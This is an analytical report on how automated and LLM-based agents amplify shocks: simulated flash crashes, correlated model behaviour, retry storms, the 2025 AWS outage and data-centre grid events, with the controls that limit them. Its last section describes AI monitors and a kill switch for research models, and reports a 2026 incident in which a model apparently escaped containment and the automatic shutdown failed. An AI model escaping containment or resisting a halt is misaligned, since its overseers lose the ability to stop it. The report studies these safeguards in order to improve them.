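Wang and Saxena count any fall of 5% or more as a flash crash. After the fake headline, 100 DeepSeek agents caused a flash crash in 2% of runs, 150 in 30% and 200 in 92%. Every run with 300 or more agents crashed, whichever of the three models the agents used.

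Four hundred agents together own 120,000 shares, the same number as in the ten-minute sale, but they sell them in four minutes. That rate, about 500 shares a second, is enough to lower the price by about $6. The average fall was larger, at 9.6%, partly because price impact grew as the market became volatile. When Wang and Saxena switched off that growth, flash crashes stopped in the runs with 200 agents but still occurred in every run with 400.

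The agents' owners lost 5.2% compared with holding their shares. Anyone who had shorted the share before posting the headline would have profited without hacking any of the agents.

DeepSeek agents also amplified selling by other traders. With 400 of them in the market, the ten-minute sale pushed the price down 6.7% instead of 2.6%, and the five-minute sale pushed it down 17.3% instead of 9.2%. With 400 Gemini agents, the falls were 4.6% and 10.8%. Luna agents had no effect on either fall because they ignored price moves. Wang and Saxena estimated the probabilities for each market state from only nine answers, but when they resampled those answers, the 17.3% figure mostly stayed between 15.8% and 18.1%.

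The next table shows how the results for DeepSeek agents changed when Wang and Saxena altered one condition at a time.

| | Headline runs that crashed, 200 agents | Headline runs that crashed, 400 agents | Fall after the five-minute sale, 400 agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard version | 92% | 100% | 17.3% |
| Decisions every 2 minutes | 100% | 100% | 24.6% |
| Decisions every minute | 100% | 100% | 35.9% |
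| Each sale split into two orders | 13–17% | 100% | 13.2% |
| Each sale split into four orders | 0% | 100% | 11.2% |
| Each agent decides on its own cycle, every 1 to 10 minutes | 0% | 13% | 13.3% |
| Limit Up-Limit Down pauses | 92% | 100% | 12.9% |

Faster agents did more damage because they had more chances to sell while the price was low. If each agent has a 50% chance of selling every time it checks a falling market, half of the agents still hold their shares after one decision, but only about 6% do after four. A faster model would therefore make the crash worse if it were just as likely to sell at each decision.

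Splitting sales gave the value traders more time to buy, so it took more agents to cause a crash. Varying the agents' cycles had a similar effect, but even then 600 agents crashed the market in 97% of headline runs.

Limit Up-Limit Down did not pause trading in any of 300 headline runs with 200 or 400 agents. Because the agents' orders arrived over four minutes, the five-minute average that sets the price band fell along with the price. After the five-minute sale, trading paused about twice per run, but DeepSeek agents still made the fall about 40% deeper than it would have been with no agents and no pauses.

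### Freezing orders, limiting losses and checking the news

Wang and Saxena examined the code of seven open-source trading agents and found that none enforced a position limit or a stop-loss outside the language model. Most of these programs are research prototypes that cannot send orders. In live trading, brokers would add the checks that Rule 15c3-5 and RTS 6 require, but those checks screen for orders that are too large or exceed a client's limits. All 400 orders would probably pass, because a sale of 300 shares at $100 is worth only $30,000 and a customer who owns the shares is entitled to sell them.

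The experiment tested three controls that do not depend on the model's judgement:

- An automatic freeze blocks the agents' new orders for ten minutes if the price falls within one minute by more than three times its normal variation. Judging by the random price movements in the simulation, a fall of roughly 0.2% is enough.
- Hard limits stop an agent from holding more than 300 shares, and from trading at all once it has lost 3% of a full position.
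- A source check prevents an agent from acting on a headline until a second source confirms it.

The table shows the average of the deepest falls with 400 DeepSeek agents.

| | Fake headline | Ten-minute sale | Five-minute sale |
|---|---|---|---|
| No agents | 0.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |
| Agents without controls | 9.6% | 6.7% | 17.3% |
| Source check | 0.1% | 6.7% | 17.3% |
| Hard limits | 3.6% | 3.3% | 9.2% |
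| Automatic freeze | 1.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |
| All three | 0.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |

The source check worked only against the headline, because the agents reacted to prices in the other two shocks. It also had to work for nearly every agent. When it failed for a random half of 400 agents, the market still crashed in 88% of runs. Checking who published a story would not have been enough to catch the real hoaxes, which came from a hacked news account, a press-release service and accounts that looked official.

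The hard limits stopped an agent from trading once it had lost 3%, and left it holding its shares. This worked well against the shocks other than the headline. After the headline, agents sold before they had lost anything, so the limits acted too late and 6% of those runs still crashed. Wang and Saxena also tried a stop-loss, which sells an agent's shares at the same 3% loss. With the stop-loss, the price fell by more than half in 400 of 450 runs.

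Agents that bought at similar prices reach a 3% loss at almost the same moment. If all 400 sold their combined 120,000 shares at once, the price would fall by about $48 even at the initial impact of $0.0004 a share. The value traders are too slow to prevent this, since at a price of $52 they buy fewer than 4,000 shares a second. The automatic freeze also failed, because the stop-loss orders bypassed it. With both the freeze and the stop-loss orders in place, all 150 runs of the five-minute sale ended in collapse. A stop-loss that protects one investor can therefore ruin several hundred who use the same threshold, much as portfolio insurance did in 1987.

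The freeze was the most effective single control, but it interrupted ordinary trading. In an hour without a shock, it halted trading an average of 0.6 times with 400 DeepSeek agents and 2.4 times with 400 Gemini agents. The Gemini figure was higher because the agents' own purchases moved the price. Raising the trigger from three to five times normal variation reduced these false alarms to 0.2 and 1.5 an hour, respectively, and weakened protection only slightly.

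Freezing orders could also stop investors from selling when bad news is true. Wang and Saxena tested this with an 8% drop in the share's real value. Without controls, 400 agents pushed the price about 10% below the new value, and the agents' owners ended 4.2 to 5.9 percentage points worse off than if they had kept their shares. With the freeze and the hard limits, the price ended within 0.1% of the new value.

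These results probably make a freeze look safer than it would be in practice. In the simulation, the value traders are not agents and always know what the share is worth, so a freeze stops the sellers but leaves the most important buyers free to trade. If many buyers were agents too, a freeze would stop them as well as the sellers, as happened when market makers' programs paused together in the Flash Crash.

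### Do capable models think alike?

*Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (Ross, So and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason to doubt that using a mixture of models would reduce the risk from shared habits. The researchers presented seven LLMs with 64 trading scenarios, measured how much each model's orders responded to the gap between a share's price and its value, and compared the parts of the orders that this gap did not explain.

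If these leftovers are independent, they tend to cancel out when many agents trade. If they have an average correlation of ρ, the variance of their average across N agents is

(1 − ρ)σ² / N + ρσ²

where σ² is the variance for a single agent. The first term shrinks as N grows, but the second does not. Ross and colleagues estimated σ² at 0.021 and the second term at 0.010. With 100 agents the variance would be about 0.0101, compared with 0.0002 if they were independent. Adding more agents would barely reduce it.

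The correlation was higher between more capable models, as measured by two general rankings, and capability explained about half of the differences in correlation between pairs. Whether two models came from the same company made no significant difference. Ross and colleagues conclude that using more providers would not address the main cause of correlated behaviour.

That conclusion is stronger than the evidence. The seven models form 21 pairs, and judging by the list of models, only three of those pairs are from the same company, so the test could easily have missed an effect. Each model also appears in six pairs, so the 21 observations are not independent. The leftovers include responses to recent price trends and analysts' opinions, which capable models may agree about for good reasons, so they are not necessarily mistakes.

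Agreement among agents was useful when their information was accurate. In a simulated market with one stock, Ross and colleagues replaced traders who bought and sold at random with agents using one of three LLMs. The price stayed closer to the stock's value as the number of agents increased.

The result reversed when every agent read eight comments claiming that the stated value was 25% to 30% too high and urging agents to trade on a lower figure. With only LLM agents in the market, the average pricing error was five to seven times as large as with random traders. Only 42% of the orders from Claude Sonnet 4.6, the most capable of the three models, moved the price in the right direction. These results are good evidence that shared misinformation is dangerous, but weaker evidence for the claim in the paper's title. All the LLM agents in a given market ran the same model, so the experiment did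 not test whether a mixture of models would have been safer, and three models are too few to show that the most capable models do the most harm.

### Why more providers did not reduce market-wide selling

Kohli studied a larger system, in which agents manage clients' savings across 20 shares. The earlier finding that their views amount to about two independent investors follows from a short calculation. The correlation between two clients' agents is

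ρ = (1 − h) × (c + (1 − c) × H)

- h is the part of an agent's view that depends on the individual client, which Kohli sets at 0.4.
- c is the part of the models' views that all providers share, set at 0.48.
- H is the chance that two clients use the same provider. One provider had 80.5% of worldwide chatbot use in September 2026, which makes H about 0.66.

These values give a correlation ρ of 0.49. N agents with that correlation are equivalent to N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ) independent ones, which approaches 1/ρ, or 2.0, as N grows. Spreading clients over very many providers would bring H close to zero but raise this limit only to 3.5. Kohli took the value of c from Ross and colleagues, so the two studies are not independent evidence on this point.

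Kohli then measured how far the agents' own trading lowered the whole market over the worst 1% of five-day periods. When agents managed 5% of the market, the drop was about 1.4%. The table shows how several measures changed this drop.

| Measure | Change in market-wide selling |
|---|---|
| Ten equal providers instead of the current concentration | No measurable change |
| Trades spread over five days | −24% |
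| A participation breaker, which caps the agents' combined trading on days when it becomes too heavy | −35% |
| Different risk-rule settings for different clients | −52% |
| The last three together | −63% |

Using models from more providers did not help because a model's choices mostly move money from one share to another. Suppose 100 agents each sell $1,000 of one company's shares and buy $1,000 of another's. The first share falls and the second rises, but the market as a whole hardly moves. But an automatic rule that makes every agent cut its holdings by a tenth after a volatile week lowers almost all share prices at once. Such rules work the same way whichever provider's model the agent uses.

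The best way to reduce market-wide selling depended on the rule that triggered it. Some agents reduced their holdings when volatility rose. They all saw the same volatility at the same time, so giving them different settings cut market-wide selling by 65%, compared with 19% for slower trading. Other agents halved their holdings after a client had lost 15%. Clients already reached that loss at different times, so varying the threshold made no measurable difference, but slower trading cut the selling by 34%.

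The participation breaker limited trading on 14.6% of days when used alone, but on only 0.7% when combined with varied settings and slower trading. The combination caused clients no measurable loss. Adding random noise to the agents' opinions made them trade far more and raised both costs and market-wide selling.

Kohli also replayed past crises with agents managing 10% of the market. The agents would have deepened the 2020 fall by 8.6 percentage points, or by 2.5 points with the three measures in place. In the slower decline of 2008, they would have made the final low slightly shallower, because they sold early and had begun to buy back before the market reached it.

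Having more providers helped in one situation, when a single provider's model went wrong. When a false signal reached only the largest provider, whose model ran about 80% of the agents, the market fell by 1.05%, compared with 0.19% when the affected provider was one of ten equal ones. When the false signal reached every provider, the market fell by about 1.2% in both cases.

Wang and Saxena's mixed population seems to contradict this, but its smaller price drop came mainly from having fewer agents that sell when prices fall. After the five-minute sale, the price fell by 12.8% with agents split evenly between three models, compared with 17.3% with only DeepSeek agents. The variety itself added little, since 12.8% is close to 12.4%, the average of the three models' separate results. With only Luna agents, the price fell by just 9.2%.

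In Wang and Saxena's experiment, the LLM itself decides whether to sell after a fall, so changing the model changes the selling rule, whereas in Kohli's the selling rule is a separate program that stays the same when the model changes. Wang and Saxena's market also has only one stock, so agents cannot move their money to another company, and every sale adds to the fall.

The results agree on shared news. All three models sold on the fake SEC headline, and the mixed population crashed the market in 92% of runs with 200 agents and in every run with 400. Mixing models helps if some of them react differently to the event, but the number of providers is a poor predictor of whether they will.

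### When identical agents disagree

Agents that share a model do not always act together. *Financial stability in the age of artificial intelligence* (Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues, 2026) compared LLMs with Q-learning agents in a simulated investment fund. Each agent chose whether to stay invested or withdraw its money, and heavy withdrawals could ruin the fund for those who stayed.

Suppose investors get $100 for certain if they withdraw, while those who stay get $110 if most others also stay but nothing if the others leave. Each investor does best by doing what they expect most others to do. Economic theory alone is not enough to predict which they will choose. In the experiment, this uncertainty arose only when the fund's investments were in middling condition. A strong enough fund could survive even if everyone withdrew.

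The Q-learning agents all withdrew, even from strong funds. While learning, they had sometimes stayed and lost everything, so they learned the same kind of caution as the trading agents in the last section. That caution raised the trading agents' profits, but it made all the Q-learning agents worse off.

The LLMs never withdrew from a strong fund. When the fund was middling, some withdrew and some stayed, even though they were identical and had the same instructions, because they predicted different things about what the others would do. When each LLM also received its own slightly inaccurate estimate of the fund's condition, their predictions became more alike and they tended to act together. Giving agents different information can therefore make them behave more alike, so diversity may not always reduce herding.

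Anand and colleagues identified these expectations by having another LLM read the agents' written reasoning, which may not show what determined their choices. The pattern of withdrawals does not depend on that interpretation, and it also fits the other experiments. A headline about fraud gave the agents in Wang and Saxena's study an obvious reason to sell, whereas nothing about the middling fund indicated what agents should expect of each other.

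### What the simulations leave out

None of these studies shows how likely a crash is in a real market. Wang and Saxena's main result depends on several hundred agents holding the same thinly traded share, seeing the same story and selling without their owners' approval. Deeper markets needed proportionally more agents to crash. With five times the depth, 1,500 agents crashed the market in every run. Those 1,500 agents would be only about 1% of Robinhood's agentic accounts, but it is much less likely that 1% of accounts would each hold $30,000 of one share and rely on similar models.

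The models also had to answer a single prompt without looking for a second source. An agent with access to several news services might do better, especially if it was as sceptical as Luna sometimes was. However, the basic result does not seem to depend on using measured probabilities. When Wang and Saxena let Luna make each agent's decisions live in the ten minutes after the headline, 9 of 10 runs with 200 agents crashed, the same as before.

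Kohli's agents follow fixed rules instead of using language models, and they trade only large US companies. Kohli set the correlation between their views to match measurements of real language models. Neither Kohli's market nor Wang and Saxena's includes traders who anticipate the agents. Such traders could soften a fall by buying early, or deepen it by selling first, as some did in 1987.

In *Project Logos* (2026), the BIS, the Bank of England and Germany's Bundesbank have started to build a test market. They will use it to compare LLM-based portfolio managers with managers that follow simple rules, under the same controlled conditions. Their aims include finding out what makes the agents' decisions correlated, whether stress amplifies the correlation and which interventions change it. The project was still under way in June 2026.

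### What regulators are considering

That month, Democrats on the US House Financial Services Committee sent SEC chair Paul Atkins 13 questions about "correlated trading decisions" and "herding behavior" by AI agents at registered brokers, according to Wang and Saxena. It is unclear who would be liable if such agents caused losses. Roberts reports that Robinhood does not consider hosting agents to be financial advice, and compares an agent's suggestions to those of a friend or the internet.

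The AFM wants a named person or company to be responsible for each agent that can place or cancel orders. An agent created by another agent would inherit its creator's regulatory status. This would make it easier to assign blame, but it would not prevent a crash like the one Wang and Saxena simulated, in which each of 400 owners could be responsible for one small, legal sale.

The AFM therefore also recommends testing whether models react to stress at the same time, and examining how different firms' algorithms interact as well as each firm's algorithms on their own. It suggests that market-abuse rules may need to be reinterpreted to cover people who plant false information for trading models to read. The EU's market-abuse ban already covers "any other behaviour" that sends misleading signals about prices.

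Testing for joint reactions would be easier if regulators could see the agents' combined trading. Kohli proposes that brokers add up their clients' trades and report only the totals, with a little random noise added to protect individuals. In 240 simulated economies, an index combining these totals with volatility and price impact explained 56% of the variation in later market-wide selling, while the concentration of model providers explained none. The same totals could trigger the participation breaker. With 10 million clients, the noise made no difference to how well the breaker worked, but with 100,000 clients and the strictest privacy setting, the noise triggered the breaker on many days when trading was normal.

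Breeden raised the possibility of new guardrails, similar to circuit breakers or kill switches, that would limit or stop trading across the market if faulty AI models caused a meltdown, and asked whether agents' objectives could take account of public policy. Anand and colleagues also suggest circuit breakers to curb mass withdrawals. Wang and Saxena's experiment suggests that the trigger for such measures would need careful design, since the existing pause for individual shares missed every crash that began with a headline.

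Breeden thinks it is probably unrealistic to rely on a person to check everything an agent does. By default, Robinhood has customers approve each trade, which would at least delay some sales and spread out the rest. But customers can turn this setting off, and Robinhood plans a feature called Loops that will let an agent trade overnight while its owner sleeps.

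## Comparable failures in online pricing, cloud services and power grids

Automated programs have also destabilised shared systems that have no exchange or order book, and sometimes no prices. The feedback loops are much like those in trading, but trading controls are harder to apply to these systems. A trading halt depends on a signal that everyone can see, an operator that can stop all the traders, and trades that can wait 15 minutes.

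### The $23 million textbook

In spring 2011, a biology lab wanted another copy of *The Making of a Fly*, an out-of-print book on developmental biology. Eisen reports in *Amazon's $23,698,655.93 book about flies* that Amazon listed used copies from $35.54 and two new copies, the cheaper at $1,730,045.91.

The two sellers of new copies each used a program that set its price as a multiple of the other's. One seller, profnath, charged 0.9983 times the price of its rival, bordeebook. Bordeebook charged 1.270589 times profnath's price, according to Gizmodo's *How a Book Accidentally Gets Priced at $23 Million on Amazon*. Each rule makes sense on its own. Undercutting a rival slightly attracts buyers who look for the lowest price. A seller with a better reputation can charge more than a rival, and a seller with no copy in stock needs a margin to buy the rival's copy and resell it.

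Together, the rules multiplied both prices in every round by

0.9983 × 1.270589 ≈ 1.268

Gawker's *Why Amazon Charged $23,698,655.93 for a Genetics Textbook* reports that bordeebook was asking $2,198,177.95 when the lab first looked. Ten rounds of this multiplication raise that price almost exactly to the peak of $23,698,655.93. If profnath's copy had started at $40, the whole climb would have taken about 55 rounds. According to The Scholarly Kitchen's *Algorithmic Pricing on Amazon* (2011), the climb ended on 18 April, when profnath noticed.

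A share price can't rise for long unless somebody keeps buying, but a listed price can rise without any sales. Because the loop didn't depend on sales, nothing in this market limited the price increases, and they did little harm beyond any sales the two sellers missed.

Either seller could have stopped the loop alone. If profnath had never charged more than $400, bordeebook's price would have stopped rising at $508. In the earlier example of ten funds, by contrast, one fund's caution made little difference because the gains added up. A smaller multiplier would not have been enough to produce a sensible price. If both sellers had charged 0.9983 times the other's price, both prices would have halved about every 200 rounds until one seller refused to go lower.

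### When a retrained model settles down

The sellers' rules were fixed, but many programs learn their rules from data and update them as new data arrive. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) studies what happens when a model's predictions change the data used to train its next version. In one example, a bank charges higher interest to borrowers it considers risky, which makes them more likely to default.

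Suppose that 2% of a group would default at ordinary interest rates, and that each percentage point of predicted default adds half a point to the actual rate. A bank that predicts 2% sees 3% default. It retrains its model and predicts 3%, sees 3.5% default, and so on until both figures settle at 4%. If a is the rate without any feedback and ε is the extra default caused by each point of prediction, they settle at

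a / (1 − ε), if ε is below one,

which is the formula for the total fall in a market, with ε as the feedback gain.

Most models have many parameters, so the general result needs three quantities:

- ε is how far the data shift when the model's parameters change by one unit.
- β is how strongly the slope of the training error responds to a change in the data or the parameters.
- γ is how sharply the training error curves upwards around its minimum.

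Each retraining then changes the parameters by at most εβ/γ times as much as the one before. If this ratio is below one, the changes shrink and the model settles at the same point wherever it started. At a ratio of one or more, some models still settle, but Perdomo and colleagues construct others that never do.

In the bank example, β and γ are equal if the model minimises squared errors, so the ratio is 0.5. The equivalent ratio for the booksellers' rules was 1.268. If bordeebook had charged $10 plus 80% of profnath's price, the ratio would have been just under 0.8 and bordeebook's price would have settled at $49.66.

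A model can still do harm after its predictions stabilise. Suppose a bank uses a model's default predictions to set interest rates. It ends up predicting that 4% of borrowers will default, and 4% do, so the model looks accurate even though the bank's own interest rates cause half the defaults. The bank can't detect this from data collected before it used the model, just as a trading firm can't measure its program's price impact from historical prices. To measure how strongly its predictions affect defaults (ε), the bank has to change its predictions for some borrowers and compare how often they default.

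### Retry storms

Programs that use a cloud service usually resend a request if no answer arrives within a set time. This works well on ordinary days. If one attempt in ten fails at random, a program that tries up to four times fails to get an answer only once in 10,000 requests. When a service is overloaded, however, the resent requests add to the load.

Suppose users send L requests a second and a fraction f of all attempts fail. If programs keep trying until they succeed, the service receives

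L + fL + f²L + … = L / (1 − f)

attempts a second, and f acts as the feedback gain. The table shows the result for 700 requests a second.

| Attempts that fail | Load with no retries | Load with up to three retries | Load with unlimited retries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 700 | 778 | 778 |
| 50% | 700 | 1,313 | 1,400 |
| 90% | 700 | 2,407 | 7,000 |

Capping retries at three prevents about two-thirds of the load on a bad day and makes no visible difference on a normal one. Brooker (2021), an AWS engineer, warns that teams that watch only their everyday error rate will be tempted to add retries, because each addition lowers that rate but also makes small outages more likely to become lasting ones.

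A metastable failure is a breakdown that continues after its cause has gone. *Metastable Failures in the Wild* (Huang, Magnusson and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a service that can handle 1,000 requests a second and receives 700. Interference from other work cuts its capacity to 600, and retries double the load to 1,400. The service stays overloaded even after its capacity returns to 1,000.

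*Formal Analysis of Metastable Failures in Software Systems* (Alvaro, Isaacs and colleagues, 2025) shows how a brief spike in traffic can cause a lasting overload. Its simulated server handles 10 requests a second and normally receives 9.5. Programs wait nine seconds for an answer and retry up to three times. For 200 seconds the load rises to 20 requests a second, and about 100 requests pile up in the queue. A new request now waits roughly ten seconds, so by the time the server answers, the sender has given up and sent the request again. The server is constantly busy but does almost no useful work, and the queue is still full 600 seconds after the spike ends.

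Without retries, the spare capacity of 0.5 requests a second would clear a queue of 100 in about 200 seconds. Limiting new requests to 8 a second (throttling) let the simulated server recover quickly.

Metastable failures are uncommon but damaging. Huang and colleagues classify as metastable 4 of 15 major outages in a decade at Amazon's cloud business, Amazon Web Services (AWS). *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026) reports that researchers studied 22 such failures at 11 organisations and found that retries helped to sustain more than half. *Analyzing Metastable Failures* (2025), by AWS researchers, stresses that existing safeguards deal with the vast majority of cloud failures. This is consistent with the AWS outage count, because the failures that safeguards miss are the ones that last long enough to become major outages.

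Engineers have several remedies:

- With back-off, a program waits longer after each failure, for example one second, then two, four and eight.
- Jitter adds a random element to the wait. If 10,000 programs fail together and all wait exactly four seconds, the service receives 10,000 requests at once. If each waits a random time of up to eight seconds, it receives about 1,250 a second.
- A retry limit makes programs give up eventually.
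- With load shedding, the service immediately refuses requests that it can't answer in time. In the example from Huang and colleagues, it would refuse 400 of the 1,400 and answer the other 1,000 promptly. Since users are making only 700 new requests a second, the backlog would shrink.

AWS's *REL05-BP03 Control and limit retry calls* recommends the first three. The people who write each user's program have to implement those, but the operator can introduce load shedding without them. The retry rules don't help if the original requests alone exceed capacity.

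*Characterizing Metastable Faults and Failures* (Farahbakhsh, Lu and colleagues, 2026) argues that the fault lies in the combination of parts, each of which behaves sensibly. The user's program resends requests to get its answer and the server works through its queue, but each makes the other's job harder. In the paper's model, the server can handle 35 requests per time step and receives 30. Back-off removed the failure but lengthened waits, while answering original requests before retries removed it without that delay.

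They also describe a failure at a gaming platform with hundreds of millions of users, where the number of active servers kept swinging up and down without the usual overload. An alarm triggered only by high load could miss such a failure.

### Amazon's outage of October 2025

A loop can form inside a service without any customer resending a request, as happened in the AWS outage that began late on 19 October 2025 (AWS, *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption*).

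AWS uses a program to update the internet addresses of its services, and runs several copies for safety. One slow copy overwrote a new list of addresses with an old one, and a faster copy then deleted the old list because it was out of date. This left DynamoDB, a database that many other AWS services need, with no address in Northern Virginia from 11.48 p.m. Pacific time. Engineers restored the address by 2.25 a.m., but the disruption continued for almost 12 more hours.

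One reason was the system that manages AWS's physical servers. It holds a lease on each server and has to check in every few minutes to keep it. Many leases had run out while the database was unavailable. When the database came back, the system tried to renew them all, but there were so many that renewals timed out before they finished, and each failure added another attempt to the queue. AWS calls this "congestive collapse", and its engineers had no established procedure for it. At 4.14 a.m. they began throttling incoming work and restarting some of the machines, which emptied the queues, and by 5.28 a.m. the system had renewed every lease.

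Because this work was delayed, new virtual servers started before their network settings arrived, so they sometimes failed automatic health checks. The health-check system removed them from service, then put them back when the next check succeeded. This switching overloaded the system, and the resulting delays triggered an automatic failover that took working capacity out of service. Connection errors ended after engineers switched off the failover at 9.36 a.m.

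A safeguard that reacts to signs of trouble had itself reduced capacity, much as market makers' programs withdrew their bids in the Flash Crash. AWS plans to keep the failover but limit how much capacity a single load balancer, which spreads requests across servers, can remove. It also plans to throttle some incoming work according to queue length, which is a good signal because it measures the work the system has not finished. Retries can raise the number of incoming requests without any increase in user demand, so that number can be misleading, as trading volume was on 6 May 2010.

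AWS wrote this account itself and did not estimate how much customers' retries added to the load. But it was unusually open about its own mistakes, and the order of events supports its explanation, because recovery began soon after engineers reduced the work in the queue.

### Data centres that left the grid together

A power grid has to match supply to demand from moment to moment. Operators have long planned for the sudden loss of a power station, but not for the sudden loss of a similar amount of demand.

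On the evening of 10 July 2024, a device that protects a 230-kilovolt line from lightning failed. The control system tried to reconnect the line three times from each end, which caused six faults in 82 seconds. Each fault lasted less than a tenth of a second, and the grid's protective equipment cleared all of them properly. But about 1,500 megawatts of data-centre demand disappeared, according to *Incident Review Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions*, a report by the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which writes the grid's reliability standards.

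The main cause was a counting rule. Many data centres switch to their own backup power after three voltage disturbances within a minute, and stay off the grid until somebody reconnects them by hand. The third disturbance came 16 seconds after the first, and about 1,260 megawatts of demand dropped off the grid at that moment. By NERC's timings, a threshold of four would have delayed the switch by only five seconds. A threshold of five would have kept these data centres connected, if their equipment could tolerate the disturbances, because there were never five within a minute.

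The grid's frequency rose only slightly, from 60 to 60.047 hertz, and returned to normal in about four minutes. Operators brought the voltage down by removing some equipment from service.

The same area had a much larger loss of demand on 22 July 2026, and this time there was feedback. According to PJM, which runs the grid in Virginia and much of the eastern United States, a mechanical failure on one line led data centres to disconnect 2,970 megawatts. The drop in demand raised the voltage, which led others to disconnect a further 1,099 megawatts. If the whole second wave was a reaction to the first, the feedback gain was about 0.37. PJM measured a net drop in demand of 3,779 megawatts, and its operators rebalanced supply and demand within nine minutes.

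Disconnecting from the grid early makes sense for a single data centre because, according to Power Magazine, switching to batteries causes almost no disruption compared with losing computers in the middle of their work. But companies copied the same designs from site to site, so their protective systems now react together. This is a monoculture even without a shared AI model, and it resembles the identical stop-loss orders in the simulated market of language-model agents.

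NERC's January 2025 review recommended precautions including studies of how much demand a fault might disconnect and agreements on how fast data centres return to the grid. On 16 July 2026, six days before the largest event, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission ordered NERC to write enforceable standards for large computing loads and submit the first of them by 31 December. The first standards will not include rules on staying connected through brief disturbances, which PJM expects in 2027. A PJM executive pointed out that such requirements need to be in place before the demand arrives.

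### AI agents in shared services

The clearest cases so far of AI overloading a shared online service involve the volume of traffic. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, reported in April 2025 that the bandwidth used to download its images and videos had grown by 50% since January 2024, largely because of programs collecting data for AI companies. Bots accounted for about 35% of page views but 65% of the most resource-intensive traffic, because they also request rarely viewed pages that the servers don't keep ready.

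In January 2026 Daniel Stenberg, lead developer of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, announced that the project would stop paying for reports of security flaws. It had received a flood of worthless reports, many written with AI. A report took almost no effort to produce but used up volunteers' time. The overload itself did not cause much more activity in either case, so the burden grew with the number of bots or reports instead of escalating on its own.

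Agents that respond to failure could create a real feedback loop. An ordinary program resends the same request, so a service can recognise the repeat and handle it after first-time requests, as Farahbakhsh and colleagues suggest. An AI agent may reword its request or look for another way to get the same information, and the service would then probably treat each attempt as new. Back-off would still work, but only if the software that sends the agent's requests enforces it, so that the agent can't skip it.

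Marketplaces where agents deal with each other may also reward speed. In late 2025 Microsoft researchers released Magentic Marketplace, a simulated market in which some AI agents act for customers and others for businesses. All the models tested tended to accept the first offer they received, which made a fast reply 10 to 30 times as advantageous as a better offer. Those models are now old, and newer ones may compare offers more carefully. If they don't, businesses have a reason to answer every enquiry as quickly as possible, whether or not they have anything suitable to sell.

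The marketplace could fix much of this by collecting offers for a few seconds and then showing them all at once in random order. Stock exchanges do something similar in a reopening auction, where submitting an order first brings little benefit.

Hammond and colleagues, in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), list destabilising dynamics among the main sources of risk from interacting agents, and point out that companies still develop and test AI systems in isolation. Testing the two booksellers' programs together would have exposed their loop quickly, because 20 rounds raise the price more than a hundredfold. But neither seller had the other's program, so Amazon would have had to run the test.

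*Virtual Agent Economies* (2025), by Tomašev and colleagues, considers how easily trouble in a market of AI agents should be able to spread to the human economy. One proposal is to give each user's agent an equal budget of a special currency for bidding on scarce resources. If every request used up part of the budget, an agent that sent the same request 100 times would soon have to stop. The scheme requires a reliable way to link each agent to its user, because users could otherwise multiply their budgets by creating more agents.

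### What the trading controls need

The table shows which of a trading halt's three requirements each setting meets.

| Setting | Common signal | Operator able to stop everyone | Actions that can wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online shop | Listed prices | The shop | Almost all price changes |
| Cloud service | Queue length and error rates | The cloud company | Background tasks, but not urgent requests |
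| Power grid | Voltage and frequency | Not without cutting off power | Reconnection, but not the balancing of supply and demand |
| AI agents on many companies' services | None that covers all of them | None | Depends on the task |

Stock exchanges use circuit breakers to pause trading when prices move too sharply, but not every system can be paused in this way. Amazon could easily have frozen any listing whose price tripled within a day. A cloud company can slow some work while the rest continues, as AWS did in October 2025 when it delayed background tasks to prioritise users waiting for an immediate answer. Pausing an entire power grid would cause a blackout, so the equivalent safeguard there is almost the opposite, a requirement to stay connected during a brief disturbance.

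A kill switch requires only that somebody can identify the faulty program and has authority over it. AWS's engineers could switch off their own failover. PJM had no control over the data centres' protective systems, so it had to adjust power stations instead.

The limits that brokers apply before an order reaches the market are the easiest safeguards to transfer to other systems, because a program can check its own actions without a common signal. A maximum price for a book, a retry limit and a cap on how much capacity a load balancer may remove all work this way. They have the same weakness as in trading, where 400 small orders can each pass a size limit however large their total. Every data centre that left the grid in July 2024 disconnected only its own equipment. To limit the total disconnected, an operator would need to know how many data centres use the same settings.

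Impact-aware execution requires an agent that can detect its own effect and is free to slow down. Back-off is a crude version, in which a client treats a failed request as a sign that the service is overloaded and waits before retrying. Data centres can also slow down when they return to the grid, by adding their demand gradually, but they can't when the voltage drops, because their computers need power within milliseconds.

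### Halting models at OpenAI

AI laboratories have begun to build kill switches for their own models. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, sets out safeguards for each stage from training to public release. The Japanese outlet 日本時事新聞 reports in *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) that they include a system that can stop a research job's output within 35 seconds of an instruction.

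The system is called Control Room. According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), other AI models monitor the reasoning and actions of the models in training. If they find a serious problem, the monitoring system sends the job's ID to Control Room. The next time the job requests output from a model, the software that runs the model checks whether the job still has permission and refuses if it does not. The delay of up to 35 seconds occurs because the software stores permissions briefly instead of checking each one afresh. OpenAI is trying to shorten the delay.

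According to OpenAI's *Control Room*, research models stop producing output if the Control Room system itself breaks down. When Knight Capital's position limit failed, by contrast, trading continued. Stopping by default suits research, which can usually wait, but it would be a poor choice for a model that helps to run a power grid. OpenAI uses separate arrangements for its public services.

Stopping a model also takes longer than the 35-second halt itself. In September 2026 OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert about a research model within 15 minutes, and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown then failed, and the run continued for another two and a half hours until somebody stopped it by hand, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026). With a working 35-second halt, the incident would have lasted up to about 19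 minutes, nearly all of it spent noticing the problem and deciding what to do.

Control Room covers only research jobs on OpenAI's own computers. It can't take back a message that a model has already sent. If agents from several companies were overloading the same service, each company would have to decide separately to stop its own agents.
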